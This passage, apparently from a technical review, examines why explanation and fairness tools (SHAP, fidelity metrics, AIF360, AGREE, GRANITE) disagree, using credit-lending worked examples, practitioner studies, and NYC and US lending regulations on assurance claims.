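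XGBoost (2026) adopted the new algorithm in version 3.3.0. The shap package uses XGBoost's own code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so shap users with a recent version of XGBoost also get the new algorithm. It estimates the same quantity as before, so two trees that make identical predictions can still get different scores.

The problem remains for some other models. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the shap package on random forests that classified texts. In forests up to 100 levels deep, the sum of the scores was off by around a billion. A forest limited to 20 levels did not have this error. Rerunning the program won't expose an error like this, because it would be the same each time. A user can usually catch it by checking that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

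## Can a quality score or an average settle which explanation is right?

If a lender has two conflicting explanations of the same refusal, scoring them for fidelity may not settle which is right, because the score depends on choices much like the ones that caused the conflict. Averaging the explanations can produce a ranking that neither supports.

### How fidelity tests work

Most fidelity tests alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If those inputs matter, the prediction should change a lot. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an open-source benchmark for explanation methods, uses two such tests. PGI alters the top inputs, so a larger change is better, while PGU alters the remaining inputs, so a smaller change is better. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points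 out that such tests usually use the size of each score and ignore its sign, so an explanation isn't penalized for getting a sign wrong.

A test also needs new values for the inputs it alters. The lender's score is again f = x1 + 3·x2, where x1 is years in the job and x2 is the change in income. The applicant with x1 = 6 and x2 = 1 scores 9.

| How the test alters one input | Change in score from x1 | Change in score from x2 | Input that matters most |
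|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | 6 | 3 | x1 |
| Replaces it with the average, from (5, 0) | 1 | 3 | x2 |
| Adds a random amount between 0 and 1 | 0.5 on average | 1.5 on average | x2 |

The first two rows match the applicant's SHAP scores computed against zero and against the average applicant. For this model, the test repeats the explanation's calculation, so each explanation scores better when the test uses the same reference. The result can't help a lender that hasn't already decided which reference it wants.

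Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. They studied the deletion test, which replaces inputs one at a time, from most to least important, and gives a better score the faster the model's output falls. When the test replaces inputs with zeros, the best methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that hide parts of the input. When it adds uniform noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

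The same problem appears in complex models. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. In another image study, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), changing the replacement colour could reorder the methods so much that the two rankings from the same test had a rank correlation below 0.2.

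This may also explain some of OpenXAI's results. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, plain gradients had a PGI of 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and random scores 0.039, so SHAP looks barely better than chance. But a test that adds small random amounts to the inputs mainly measures the model's slopes, as in the table's third row, and gradients measure slopes too, while SHAP measures contributions. In Blattner and colleagues' tests on credit models, which moved the inputs to better values instead, the SHAP tools clearly beat random lists.

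### Retraining the model, or planting the answer

Altered inputs can be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a classifier's confidence drops when half a photograph is greyed out, the cause may be the missing detail or the strange grey area. Picard and colleagues also examined the insertion test, which starts with a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable than the deletion test's, but about 80% of its score came from images that were abnormal for the model.

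More realistic replacements can put back the information the test removed. Suppose a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow and an image generator fills the gap, the generator will probably draw more snow, and the prediction won't change. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements either leave information in the image or make it abnormal. They built an image that carries almost no information for a particular model. This gave a better compromise, but using that image as the reference is still a choice.

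Retraining the model avoids abnormal inputs. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which removes the top-ranked inputs from the data and retrains the model. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed inputs were important. But the lender doesn't use this new model. Suppose the original model relies entirely on one column, and the data contain an exact copy of it. After the test removes the first column, the new model can use the copy and be just as accurate. The test would give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified the only input the original model used.

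Another approach is to generate artificial data in which the researchers know which inputs determine the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues explain why this can fail. If the outcome depends only on inputs A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a model could learn to use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then score badly because it didn't name A and B.

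OpenXAI's data generator is designed to prevent this. It creates well-separated clusters of cases, makes the inputs independent within each cluster, and sets which inputs matter in each one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on these data will rely on the right inputs. But real inputs such as income and debt are usually correlated, and a method that does well on the artificial data may do badly on real data.

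Even for a model simple enough to read, researchers use different answer keys. In OpenXAI's test on the home-equity data, plain gradients had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the key, so the key must rank inputs by the model's weights. SHAP and gradient times input both scored 0.29. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies each weight by the input's value to get its key. For the applicant at (6, 1), OpenXAI's key would be (1, 3) and Barr and colleagues' would be (6, 3), so the keys rank the two inputs in opposite order.

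Integrated gradients also scored 1.00 in OpenXAI, which is odd. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, the standard version gives each feature the same score as gradient times input. OpenXAI's version apparently leaves out the last step, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. A lender that chose integrated gradients because of this result could install a standard version and get different rankings.

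### Do the quality metrics agree?

Fidelity tests can conflict even when they use the same reference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares a test that removes the named inputs with one that keeps only those inputs. In an example adapted from the paper, a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. The lender can name two reasons.

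| Reasons named | Fall in risk when both are removed | Risk when only these two remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and credit inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| High balances and missed payments | 7 | 3 |

The second pair scores better on the removal test, because removing the high balances eliminates the whole 4-point penalty. The first pair scores better on the other test, because high balances add nothing without a short history. Both tests are accurate. The removal test measures how much the score depended on the named reasons, and the other measures how much of the score those reasons can produce by themselves. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of fidelity is incomplete, and that a user has to decide what an explanation claims about the model before testing the explanation.

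Barr and colleagues at the US bank Capital One checked how often metrics conflict in practice. They compared explanations from two versions of SHAP and from integrated gradients, each with four references, on five tabular datasets. They scored the explanations with PGI, with ablation, which alters inputs in order of importance and tracks the model's accuracy, and with a metric that measures how similar an explanation is to all the others. The three metrics showed little agreement about which explanations were best.

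Barr and colleagues also deliberately made explanations worse by giving a growing share of people somebody else's explanation. Only the ablation score got steadily worse, as it should. PGI may have failed because their version adds small random amounts to numerical inputs, so it mainly rewards inputs with large weights. In a logistic regression those weights are the same for everyone, so another person's explanation may score nearly as well.

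PGI's results also depended on how many inputs it altered, a setting the analyst can change. For integrated gradients on a dataset of spam emails, the best-scoring reference was a set of cases from the opposite class when the test altered up to 11 inputs, a sample of the training data for 12 to 41, and the median of each input for 42 or more.

More recent benchmarks cover more metrics and kinds of data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses five metrics, including fidelity metrics from Quantus, a library for testing explanations. The problem also affects explanations that language models write. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two fidelity metrics gave opposite results on about 48% of the explanations for one set of questions.

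*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, found more agreement. It applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. Five fidelity metrics ranked the methods in similar orders, and a sixth correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with the rest.

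The monotonicity and infidelity metrics seem to have failed because they couldn't distinguish between the methods. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1 and was usually 0, while infidelity gave almost every method nearly the same score. Their lack of correlation is therefore poor evidence that they measure a different kind of fidelity.

The agreement among the other metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all used the same replacement values, as did the explanation methods that needed such values. Occlusion, which ranked among the best for fidelity, works almost the same way as the tests, by hiding part of a document and recording how the prediction changes. But shared values can't explain the whole ranking, because raw attention also did well. It reads the weights a network gives to different parts of its input and needs no replacement values.

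The three best methods overall (occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients) still showed "limited consensus". On one set of scanned documents, the model appeared to rely mostly on the page image according to raw attention, but mainly on the text according to integrated gradients. Blattner and colleagues found that high-fidelity tools tend to agree on credit models, but a good fidelity score evidently doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

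### What an average means

If no test can pick a winner, an analyst might average the rankings. Suppose two methods rank four inputs like this:

| Input | Method A | Method B | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Income | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Late payments | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Savings comes first in the average, although neither method ranked it first. If A and B measure different quantities, both rankings may be correct, but the average measures neither quantity.

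Averaging is easier to defend when the methods estimate the same quantity. If four runs of KernelSHAP differ only in their independent random draws, their average has half the typical error of a single run. Averaging SHAP scores can also make sense when the references differ. For the applicant at (6, 1), the scores are (6, 3) against zero and (1, 3) against the average applicant, so their mean is (3.5, 3). These are the exact SHAP scores for background data that give the two references equal weight. The same holds for any model, because marginal SHAP already averages over its reference cases. Still, few lenders would want to compare an applicant with an equal mixture of zeros and the average applicant. Averages of ranks, or of scores in different units, don't have even this interpretation.

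Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, propose a weighted average that gives more influence to methods that agree with the others. They measure agreement by comparing several people at once, so if one method gives two applicants similar explanations, the other method should too. They argue that this can combine the strengths of several methods and reduce the effect of unreliable ones.

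Relying on agreement between methods works if agreement is a sign of accuracy, but methods can agree because they are nearly the same. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad usually give similar results, so including both would give slopes more influence than contributions. Barr and colleagues warn that if most candidate explanations are poor, choosing the one closest to the rest will probably select a poor one. With only two methods, each agrees equally with the other, so AGREE gives both the same weight and the result is a plain average.

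Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on neural networks for eight datasets. When they combined explanations of individual predictions, AGREE matched or beat plain averaging on seven of the eight. For explanations of the whole model, it was no better than averaging. They used the combined scores to weight the inputs of a separate model, which predicts each case from its nearest neighbours, and checked how well that model performed. This doesn't directly measure fidelity to the neural networks, because an explanation could do well by highlighting inputs that help to predict the outcome, even if the neural network didn't use them.

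### Making the explanations agree

Another proposal, from Schwarzschild and colleagues in 2023, is to train the model so that explanation methods agree, by adding a penalty for disagreement to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. This could suit a lender that is still building its model, if the loss of accuracy is small. It doesn't help explain a decision an existing model has already made, because retraining produces a different model. Agreement also doesn't make an explanation informative, because two models can get identical scores from both SHAP and integrated gradients and still respond in opposite ways to the same small change.

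Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, leave the model unchanged and look for groups of cases in which the methods agree. One of their examples is the model

f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

where x2 is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that ignores interactions gives x1 a score of zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel out across the data. A method that counts the whole interaction gives it 3·x1·x2. If the analyst separates the cases by x2, both methods give 3·x1 in one group and −3·x1 in the other.

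GRANITE finds such groups automatically by building a decision tree that splits the data wherever a split most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods. Herbinger and colleagues tried it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. For a boosted-tree model, they compared a method that includes interactions with one that averages them out. Splitting the data into two groups left 30% of the original disagreement, up to four groups left 12%, and up to eight left 4%. In one analysis, the first split separated working days from other days, which makes sense because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

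GRANITE can also reduce disagreement between the marginal and conditional rules. With up to eight groups, 11 to 16% of the disagreement about individual predictions remained, depending on the model. GRANITE deals only with interactions and the replacement of absent inputs, so it wouldn't correct other sources of conflict between tools, such as random errors. Herbinger and colleagues warn that if an input's effect changes gradually, the tree may need too many groups for people to understand.

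Splitting the data changes the reference too, because each case is compared only with others in its group. A group of one person would produce perfect agreement, since every score would be zero. GRANITE avoids this by setting a minimum group size, but the effect can still matter in larger groups. Suppose GRANITE puts all applicants with a missed payment in one group, and a lender refuses one of them. If the model only checks whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, the explanation will give that input a score of zero, because everyone in the group has missed one. Unless the lender also states how the group was defined, the applicant might never learn that the missed payment counted.

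## How should a practitioner choose among conflicting outputs?

Quality scores and averages can't settle a conflict by themselves, so the practitioner has to choose. Studies suggest that many practitioners never make that choice deliberately.

### What practitioners do

Deng and colleagues asked 11 practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit to build a model from data on Portuguese school pupils, to identify who needed extra tutoring. The participants then tried Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric would mean. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a quantity switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex, and none of them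 considered whether other columns could carry the same information. The interviews lasted only an hour, which may have encouraged shortcuts. But in a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution at work too.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners a hospital readmission problem. Twelve ran every metric the toolkits offered without asking what it meant, and accepted the model once it met thresholds they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the 10 newcomers to fairness did this, but only two of the 11 most experienced participants. All 10 who had often discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the use case. Such discussions may teach people to think about metrics, or careful people may seek them out. The toolkits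 also helped, since most newcomers didn't think about fairness at all until a tutorial introduced them to a toolkit.

Two studies suggest that few practitioners use dedicated fairness metrics. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), Das, Uddin and colleagues examined 204 public repositories that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% were tutorials or other learning projects. Of the 60 that addressed real problems, 83% relied on general measures, such as the number of false positives, and 17% used a ready-made group fairness metric. The researchers also sorted 4,212 messages from the libraries' issue pages by topic. In about a fifth, people asked for opinions, for instance on which metric to use, though some of these messages came from developers discussing their own library. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in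 the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), only two or three of 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics (the paper's tables differ), and 11 used accuracy or similar measures instead.

People choose between conflicting explanations in much the same way. In Krishna and colleagues' user study, half of the participants who encountered conflicts fell back on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method.

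### A procedure and its reasons

Each step below guards against a known cause of conflict or error, though nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Write down the decision that the answer will serve, such as whether to release a model or what to tell an applicant. Two correct outputs can answer different questions, and only the decision shows which question matters.
2. Choose the metric or attribution question before seeing any results, along with the tolerance and the comparison group. As Majumder and colleagues' results showed, an analyst who looks first can usually find support for either verdict.
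3. Recompute the metric by hand from the counts for each group. For the lender with three ethnic groups, a ratio of 0.72 by hand and 0.85 in AIF360 would reveal that someone had pooled two groups.
4. Give every tool the same model output, groups, threshold and background data. If one tool explains a credit score and another explains the probability of default, their signs will be opposite even when they agree.
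5. Measure the noise floor by rerunning each explanation tool with new random draws, including new background rows. A fairness metric needs an interval instead, because rerunning it changes nothing.
6. Test any remaining conflict by changing the disputed input and rerunning the model. The new value should be one that a real applicant could have, and linked inputs, such as debt and the ratio of debt to income, have to change together.
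7. Report whatever remains unresolved, and define each figure. An average would hide the conflict and might not measure anything.

These checks are still necessary when tools agree, because two tools that use the same unsuitable background data can agree perfectly. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat agreement as evidence that a pattern isn't an artefact of one technique, but they warn that it doesn't prove the pattern is correct or causal.

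### Which tool suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a model | Marginal SHAP, with ordinary cases as background data | An input that the model ignores scores zero |
| Tell an applicant why the model refused them | SHAP against approved applicants, then reruns with changed inputs | The applicant wants to know what separated them from people who got the loan |
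| Find reliance on a protected attribute | Reruns that change only that attribute, then selection rates for each group | The reruns detect direct use, and the rates can reveal effects that pass through other inputs |
| Compare error rates | Counts for each group, from a fairness library | An attribution doesn't show whether a decision was right |

For tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal scores by default and discussing conditional scores when inputs are structurally related. In the shap package, computing marginal scores means supplying background data.

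Checking whether a model relies on a protected attribute requires both a swap test and a comparison of selection rates. Suppose a bank swaps men and women in its records, reruns the model, and finds that no decision changes. The model may still approve fewer women because it uses occupation, which differs between men and women. Any model without a column for sex passes the swap test automatically, including the ones that participants in Deng and colleagues' study tried to fix by deleting the column. A gap in selection rates doesn't prove that the model relies on sex either, since it could come from a difference in income or debt that the bank considers relevant.

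A lender can avoid part of the choice by using a model that people can read, such as a scorecard that adds up points for a few inputs. The lender then doesn't have to estimate contributions or divide interactions among the inputs. This is a good option when the scorecard predicts about as well as the complex model. The lender still has to choose a reference, which can change the top reason, and should read the points directly instead of running explanation tools on the scorecard. In Blattner and colleagues' study, the tools disagreed even about a logistic regression, whose weights can be read from the model.

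The readable model also has to make the actual decisions. If a lender keeps a complex model and explains it with a simpler one that makes the same predictions, the reasons may be wrong. Thackshanaramana found that models with the same prediction for a case differed on at least one of their top three inputs in 76.8% of comparisons, and in 87.6% when one model was tree-based and the other linear. An audit of the simpler model could therefore flag sex as a top input when the deployed model hardly uses it, or miss it when the deployed model relies on it.

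### Letting affected people choose the metric

Choosing a fairness metric is partly a value judgement, so a data scientist has no special authority to do it alone. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) propose a way for people without technical training to take part. The name stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. In an individual session, each person uses interactive software that explains eight metrics with charts and individual cases. They then name three preferred metrics, how much unfairness they would tolerate, and their reasons. In a team session, people review the definitions and negotiate a choice.

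Luo and colleagues had 18 people rank fairness metrics for a credit model trained on the German Credit data. Seven people's first choice was conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among applicants who are alike on a relevant input, such as employment. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only an applicant's protected attribute would not change the decision. Five chose consistency, which requires similar applicants to get the same prediction. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is among the metrics that researchers use most. The gap between groups that people would tolerate ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points.

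The researchers spread people with similar preferences across three teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. All three teams agreed on a combination of metrics. The first team narrowed the options by majority vote and chose conditional statistical parity for subgroups, such as young women, with counterfactual fairness as a backup, which one member suggested using when an applicant complained. The second team accepted only unanimous decisions and got stuck because nobody changed their mind, but it eventually settled on a similar combination that also included consistency. A few members dominated the third team's debate, and that team put counterfactual fairness first.

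The study shows that people with no background in AI can discuss these metrics and agree on a choice after two one-hour sessions. Other groups might not reach the same agreement, especially if they included lenders or regulators. Eight participants found the software mentally demanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) points out that tools of this kind are built on the assumption that people understand the metrics, which earlier work had not tested.

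The teams' agreements name metrics and their order of priority but set no tolerances, so two auditors could follow the same agreement and reach opposite verdicts. As one participant described it, counterfactual fairness changes only an applicant's personal characteristics, so a model can pass while relying on proxies for them. Another participant objected that conditional statistical parity can be unfair because age affects credit history. The software also showed participants the model's score on each metric while they set their tolerances. They had no stake in the result, but a lender using this process should hide the scores until everyone has chosen.

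People may not want a single metric. In *I think this is fair* (2025), which also used credit scenarios, participants chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by their own definitions (28 times). Only six people applied the same choice to every feature they had selected.

### A checklist for attributions

For explanations, Sarpong and Commey propose a list of ten things to report. The right-hand column summarises their example entries for an invented credit model.

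| What to report | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default, one applicant |
| 2. What counts as an input, and how scores are grouped or displayed | 14 columns |
| 3. The reference or background data | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4. How the method replaces absent inputs or alters the case | Marginal rule |
| 5. The path, or the way of choosing combinations of inputs | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
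| 6. Which mathematical guarantees hold | Scores add up to the gap, among others |
| 7. Approximation error, samples and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8. Whether scores change when someone randomises the model or the training labels | Passes for the model |
| 9. A measure of fidelity and a measure of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated |

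The first five items define the target quantity and would show most of the reasons two tools disagree. The rest need more care. In the example, item 7 lists no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but item 3 lists 1,000 background cases. If those are a random sample from a larger training set, another sample would give slightly different scores.

The entry for item 9 leaves out the stability measure, and its fidelity figure is hard to interpret. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, after small random changes to the inputs. If the output is a probability, an infidelity of 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of √0.012, or about 11 percentage points, which could be larger than the changes themselves. The test also treats each score as a slope, although a SHAP score is a contribution. If a model's output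 is 3x and the applicant's x is 2 above average, the SHAP score is 6. Used as a slope, that score predicts that the output will rise by 0.6 when x rises by 0.1, but it actually rises by 0.3. A lender could therefore complete the checklist with this number and learn little about whether its explanation is right.

Sarpong and Commey also give a protocol for investigating a disagreement. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and define the inputs in the same way, then compares how they treat absent inputs and which references they use. Next, the analyst measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget. The analyst should report that the methods substantively disagree only if all of this matches.

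SHAP and LIME will rarely reach that stage with their default settings, because they alter the inputs differently. The protocol would correctly show that they measure different things, but not which result the lender should use.

### From two explanations to one statement of reasons

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 57 points, and approval requires 70. The refusal notice will give two reasons. Both of the lender's tools name late payments, but one gives short time in the job as the other reason, while the second tool gives high card use. The model's score is

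90 − 8C − 6L − 10CL − 9J

where C is 1 if card balances exceed 80% of their limits, L is 1 if there were late payments in the past year, and J is 1 if the applicant has been in the job for under two years. All three are 1 for this applicant. Among all applicants, 60% have high card use, 20% have late payments and 20% have a short time in the job, independently of one another.

| SHAP scores | Late payments | Short time in job | High card use |
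|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all applicants | −11.2 | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Compared with an approved applicant who has none of these problems | −11 | −9 | −13 |

By following the protocol, the lender quickly finds the cause. Both tools explain the same score and use the same inputs, but their references differ. When the lender gives the first tool the second tool's reference, the two sets of scores match. High card use counts for less in the first row because most applicants share it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the first tool drew 100 past applicants at random, it would rank high card use above time in the job in only about one run in fifty.

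The lender has to choose a reference for explaining the refusal to the applicant, which favours a comparison with people the model approved. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure of this kind that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It combines related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved profile, and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. But the official interpretation of the US rules gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants, so the guidance doesn't rule out the first tool's reference. The arithmetic doesn't rule it out either, since both rows add up correctly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) likewise says of its own reasons for refusals that an exact total doesn't establish that the reference is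 appropriate.

So the lender reruns the model with each combination of the disputed inputs. With three inputs, this takes eight runs.

| | Short time in job | Longer time in job |
|---|---|---|
| High card use and late payments | 57, refused | 66, refused |
| High card use only | 73, approved | 82, approved |
| Late payments only | 75, approved | 84, approved |
| Neither | 81, approved | 90, approved |

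The model refuses this applicant only when high card use and late payments occur together, so high card use belongs in the notice. The tools still rank the two factors differently, but the lender doesn't have to decide which matters more, because the refusal required both. A short time in the job doesn't belong in the notice, because a longer time would have raised the score by 9 points without changing the decision in any row. The approved combinations closest to the pass mark, with 73 and 75 points, also include a short time in the job, so a comparison with people just above the mark would leave it out too.

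The wording needs one more check. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that a large score for a group of card-related inputs doesn't show whether the problem is high use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit. Suppose the applicant owes $4,500 on cards with a total limit of $5,000. The same balance with a $10,000 limit would be only 45% of the limit and would not count against the applicant, so "your balance is too high" would be misleading. The lender should also confirm that the late payments are recorded correctly. It could then write:

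> We refused your application because you had late payments in the past year and your card balances were above 80% of your limits. Our model would have approved it if either of these had not been true and everything else had stayed the same.

This describes the model and doesn't guarantee a future loan. For example, if the applicant paid off the cards with savings, a model that also counts savings might lower the score for that reason.

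A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to try, but the lender can limit the test to reasons listed by at least one tool. Two lists of four contain at most eight different reasons, which have 256 combinations. The test would miss a reason that neither tool found. An applicant far below the pass mark might also need several changes at once. The lender should keep both original explanations, their references and the results of the reruns, so that an auditor who gets a different ranking can trace the cause.

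## What can an assurance claim rest on when tools disagree?

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, to a buyer, a regulator or the public that a system has a property. "We tested our loan model with AIF360" doesn't meet that definition, because it names software, not a property of the model, and would be true even if the model had failed every test. "We explain every decision with SHAP" has the same problem, because the shap package returns scores for any model and any background data.

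A usable claim specifies the system version, the threshold in use, and a property the system could turn out not to have. It also includes the data and settings behind the measurement, how uncertain the result is, and whether another reasonable test contradicted it.

### Two claims rewritten

The bank that approved 36 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men could replace "tested with AIF360" with this:

> Version 4 of our loan model, with a cut-off of 70 points, approved 36% of women and 60% of men. The ratio is 0.60 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.82). Our limit, set before the test, was 0.80. The data cover 100 women and 100 men who applied in early 2024. We used AIF360 0.6.1 with men as the privileged group, and checked the ratio by hand. By contrast, precision was the same for both sexes, with 83% of approved applicants repaying, although the true difference could be about 15 points either way.

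The bank might have preferred to advertise only the equal precision, but that was measured on 96 loans, too few to rule out a large gap. The interval for the ratio extends slightly above 0.80, so the evidence that the model misses the bank's limit is strong but not conclusive. The bank can't calculate true or false positive rates from its own records.

For "explained with SHAP", the property could be that the stated reasons really did stand between the applicant and the loan. The figures here are invented:

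> For each refusal, we give as reasons the two inputs that lowered the score most compared with approved applicants. We calculate them with KernelSHAP (shap 0.52.0), using 1,000 randomly chosen approved applicants as background data. We checked all 2,000 refusals from early 2026. Changing both inputs to values typical of approved applicants lifted the score above the cut-off of 70 in 84% of cases (95% interval: 82% to 86%). The figure was 85% for women and 83% for men. At least one reason changed in 9% of cases when we drew new background applicants, and in 38% when we used all applicants as the background.

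A buyer can also infer from the 84% that about one applicant in six would still have been refused after fixing both problems. The 38% comes from a comparison with all applicants, which measures something different, so it isn't an error rate. But a buyer who ran the package that way and had not seen the 84% might conclude that the lender's reasons were wrong.

### New York City fixes the formula

The law sometimes specifies which convention to use. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to divide each category's selection rate by the highest rate among the categories, separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. For the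 lender with three ethnic groups, this formula would give 0.72 for group B, whichever library the auditor used.

The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants in the combined table. These are the lowest ratios in each part of it:

| Breakdown | Lowest category | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black or African American | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |
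| Sex and race combined | Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 0.79 |

An analyst who used AIF360 to compare white applicants with everyone else would get 0.91 from the race figures. The rule prevents the auditor from choosing that more favorable comparison, but the auditor may still leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Three of the combined categories are that small, and leaving them out raises the lowest ratio from below four-fifths to 0.81, for Black men. The employer must still publish each excluded group's size and selection rate, along with the auditor's justification, so a reader can work out the missing ratios.

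With 17 people, that ratio means little anyway. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, and the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of these women. The rule doesn't require auditors to publish intervals.

The 2% limit is also a poor guard against small numbers, because it is a share and not a count. In the first example, an auditor could exclude a category of 51 people. In a second example, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include a category of four. Three of those four scored above the median, which ties the category for the highest rate in the table, and the auditor measures every other category against that rate.

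In the second example, the tool scores people instead of selecting them, and the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would learn little from this, because men and women could score above the median equally often while men took nearly all the places at the top.

The rule sets no minimum ratio. In the second example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and nothing in Local Law 144 would stop the employer from using the tool, although other discrimination law might. "Audited under Local Law 144" therefore means only that someone calculated and published the ratios. Several employers can also pool their data for one audit, so the ratios may not describe an employer's own hiring. If one employer's tool selects few women, the other employers' data could hide this.

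The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still lists the 2021 law and the 2023 rule, with no later amendment. A newer measure, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect employees but does not require audits. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

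### US lending law fixes the kind of answer

US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why, but it doesn't prescribe how to calculate the reasons. The requirement is in Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the main provisions. The reasons must be specific, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The CFPB's official commentary adds that the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons.

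Some of the tools in Blattner and colleagues' study could wrongly list an input that had helped the applicant. The applicant may be unable to spot this error, because the notice can omit the direction of an input's effect. A notice that named only "length of residence" would look the same whether long residence had helped or short residence had hurt. A lender that claims its reasons are accurate should therefore check the direction of each input's effect itself.

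Lenders can no longer rely on two CFPB circulars, which the agency withdrew in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). One covered credit refusals based on complex algorithms, and the other covered the proper use of sample forms. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* says the first had confirmed that lenders using machine learning still had to give reasons for refusals. That duty remains because it is in the regulation.

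The second change concerns group comparisons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a policy's unequal effects without any intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). If a credit-card lender's ratio of selection rates was 0.60 in both June and August, its evidence would be the same in both months, but the ratio's legal significance under the Act would have changed.

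The ratio can still matter under other laws. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The new rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation whose lawyers represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. A lender that cites "compliance with fair-lending law" should therefore name the law and the date.

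### The EU AI Act regulates the process

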